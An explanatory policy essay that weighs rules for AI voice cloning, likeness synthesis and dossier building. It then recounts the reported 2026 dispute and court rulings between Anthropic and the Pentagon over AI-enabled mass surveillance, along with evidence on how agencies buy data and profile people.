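Anyone who clones Carol's voice to trick her sister out of money commits fraud, whatever tool they use. Harassment and defamation laws cover many other cases. Enforcement is often the harder problem, as Shultz and colleagues' audit suggested.

Those laws mostly apply to the person who misused the tool, after the harm is done, and that person may be anonymous or abroad. The company that provided the tool is often easier to find, and it can act beforehand. A new law would be just as hard to enforce against small foreign websites, but not against a large speech company.

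The law has a bigger gap for accurate dossiers. If Carol's headteacher used a chatbot to learn that she was mossyboots, the headteacher would not have defrauded her or said anything false about her, and a single search is unlikely to count as harassment. European data protection law might help Carol, but American privacy law mostly exempts public posts.

Critics can also argue that nobody can cleanly separate person-targeted abilities from general skills. The filtering experiments support this argument, because filtered models could still use facts that a user supplied. The argument is a good reason not to require developers to remove a model's ability to compare texts or draw faces. It is a weaker objection to rules on what a service does for its users, such as the EU's ban on undressing tools.

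### Four criteria

A separate rule for a person-targeted capability is easier to write if the capability depends on a distinct component or dataset that a developer could withhold, or on a reference sample that a provider could check. A restriction could prevent more harm if the capability adds a lot to what older tools can do, but it would also do more damage if a large share of the use is legitimate.

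| | Voice cloning | Likeness synthesis | Dossier building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct component or dataset? | Sometimes a speaker encoder, but others can add one | Sometimes a LoRA file or face component, but many editors have the ability built in | No, it uses general reading and search |
| Reference sample needed? | Almost always | Usually, except for famous people | No, a name or a few posts can be enough |
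| Added to older tools | A great deal, since older methods needed many recordings | Speed and ease, since skilled people could already fake photographs | Low cost and scale, since investigators could already do the work |
| Legitimate share of use | Probably high, often with the speaker's agreement | High for ordinary editing, close to none for undressing strangers | Probably very high, often without the target's agreement |

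The last row is a judgement, because providers publish little about how people use these tools. It matters because even a fairly accurate safeguard can block many legitimate requests. Suppose a voice-cloning service receives a million requests, 10,000 of them abusive. If a consent check stops 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly stops 2% of the others, it blocks 9,000 abusive requests and 19,800 legitimate ones, or about two legitimate requests for each abusive one.

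A service that compiles profiles has to guess the user's purpose, which is harder to check than consent. A landlord checking a tenant and a stalker looking for a former partner might type the same request. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are abusive. If it stops half of the abusive requests and a tenth of the legitimate ones, it blocks 5,000 abusive requests and 99,000 legitimate ones, or about 20 legitimate requests for each abusive one.

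A consent requirement suits commercial voice-cloning services, with another way to verify patients who can no longer speak. For likeness synthesis, lawmakers can single out sexual images of real people, which have little legitimate use without consent, and leave most other editing alone. Neither approach works well for dossiers, because the person being profiled often hasn't agreed even when the search is legitimate. A law could instead set different limits for employers, data brokers, police forces and private individuals.

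### When the user is a government

Government profiling is the hardest case. An intelligence agency can have good reasons to investigate someone who would never consent. It can also buy data in bulk, detain people based on what it finds, and interpret the laws that limit it, often in secret.

In early 2026, these problems contributed to a public break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

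In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made what is essentially a mosaic argument. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argued that this kind of domestic surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

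The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he could not predict every exception a department of three million people might need. He called the surveillance issue a red herring and said "we're not the FBI". A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

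That assurance depends on what counts as surveillance. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. An agency could regard such analysis as lawful research, while Anthropic would call it mass surveillance. The Decoder cites a report in *The Atlantic* that the data could have included chatbot questions, search histories, GPS movements and card payments. Michael gives a different account of the breakdown. He told Pirate Wires that an Anthropic executive triggered it by asking how the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputes his version of that conversation.

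Michael also asked why the government should not buy databases when AI companies buy them and scrape the internet. The question is a fair challenge to companies that treat public data as free to use. But a company that trains a general model on millions of people's posts does not necessarily compile a file on each of them, and unlike the government, it has no power to arrest them.

Anthropic's position was not entirely consistent with its argument. Bang and Gallagher report that the company had agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law. This material can include Americans' messages to people abroad. Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* also notes that the surveillance dispute concerned only Americans. People in other countries can be profiled from scattered data just as easily.

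### What the courts have decided

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that it would designate the company a supply chain risk, which it formally did in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the second ruling.

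| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Evidence of a security risk | Too little to support the designation | "Ample support" |
| Chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |

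The district court agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could punish Anthropic for its views. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that weighing the risks was a job for the president and the head of the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, takes a similar view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military can't rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

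On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018. Neither ruling settled whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

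### Can a contract prevent profiling?

The district court found that Anthropic's restriction on surveillance was purely contractual. The company had no technical way to enforce it and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. At least one such case involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, so that case doesn't show that Anthropic could have blocked profiling on the Pentagon's systems.

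OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes more direct controls, under which OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety software and some of its security-cleared staff monitor the work. Language added on 2 March prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the service.

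Tech Policy Press warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken this clause. Suppose an agency buys the location histories of 50 million phones worldwide to look for foreign agents, and two million belong to Americans. The agency could say it had not deliberately monitored any of those Americans, even if its model analysed all of their movements. OpenAI's safety software might detect the analysis, but the company would still have to decide whether the contract allowed it.

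A contract also covers only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many others, and an agency could run an open model on its own computers. A law would apply whichever model the agency used.

### What agencies are known to do

Strong evidence shows that American agencies buy sensitive data. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT filed in support of Anthropic, collects much of this evidence. It is an advocacy document, but it cites the agencies' own memos and letters. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data.

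ACLU and CDT also describe Locate X, a product bought by US Special Operations Command. A user draws a shape on a map, sees which tracked phones were inside it, and traces where else one of them has been. The company X-Mode sold data from phone apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app, to the military. Several military agencies, including the NSA, bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

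The practice continues outside the military. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, report that FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys information on Americans from data brokers and intends to keep doing so.

There is also evidence that agencies use AI to choose or investigate targets, though more of it comes from journalists. ACLU and CDT cite an Associated Press report that Customs and Border Protection uses a program to analyse drivers' travel patterns and flag "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) cites reporting by the technology site 404 Media on ELITE, an app that Palantir built for the immigration agency ICE. The app shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their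 address is to be current.

These systems build or use profiles of particular people, but they aren't evidence that an agency has put all its purchased data into a language model to profile the whole population. Michael told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon uses commercial data to adapt its AI systems and improve its intelligence profiles, including its understanding of how people generally behave. That could mean statistical research, files on individuals or both.

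### What people fear

Amodei has warned that a government could use AI to list everyone who disagrees with it. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines federal agents using purchased data to unmask the people behind protest accounts, while AI-run fake accounts join the protesters' private chats. Ball calls this hypothetical but says the necessary technology already exists. The tests of dossier building support part of that claim, but they don't show that a government could reliably unmask everyone.

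Secrecy makes it hard to know how close any agency is to this. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study focused on the UK, draws on leaks, procurement notices and official statements. It concludes that intelligence agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and can "likely" use it to map relationships and predict movements. This caution is appropriate, but the lack of public evidence offers little reassurance because the agencies control most of the evidence.

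Mass profiling could also do great harm by being wrong. Suppose a system searched 300 million people for 1,000 who were planning violence. If it found 99% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other people, it would flag 990 real plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Agencies would then need to investigate carefully before acting, and they don't always do that. The ACLU and CDT cite at least 12 known cases in the US in which police wrongly arrested someone after relying on a mistaken face-recognition match.

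### Limiting purchases and searches

Some critics want to restrict what data government agencies can buy. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, calls on Congress to end warrantless purchases of Americans' data. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of such purchases, told Gizmodo that AI profiles built from this data would be a "chilling expansion of mass surveillance".

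Restricting data should work better for dossiers than for voice cloning, because a dossier needs information about its target. A model can't list the places someone visited last month if it has no record of that person's movements. But banning agencies from buying data would also deprive them of information about foreign spies and criminals, while companies and other governments could keep buying the same data.

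A narrower law could let agencies buy mixed datasets but require a warrant before anyone, or any AI system, searched them for a particular American. It would also have to cover automated analysis of everyone in the dataset. Otherwise, an agency could have a model pick out suspicious people without first naming any of them. Neither law would protect an American in Carol's position from an agent that read only her public posts, unless it also covered openly published material.
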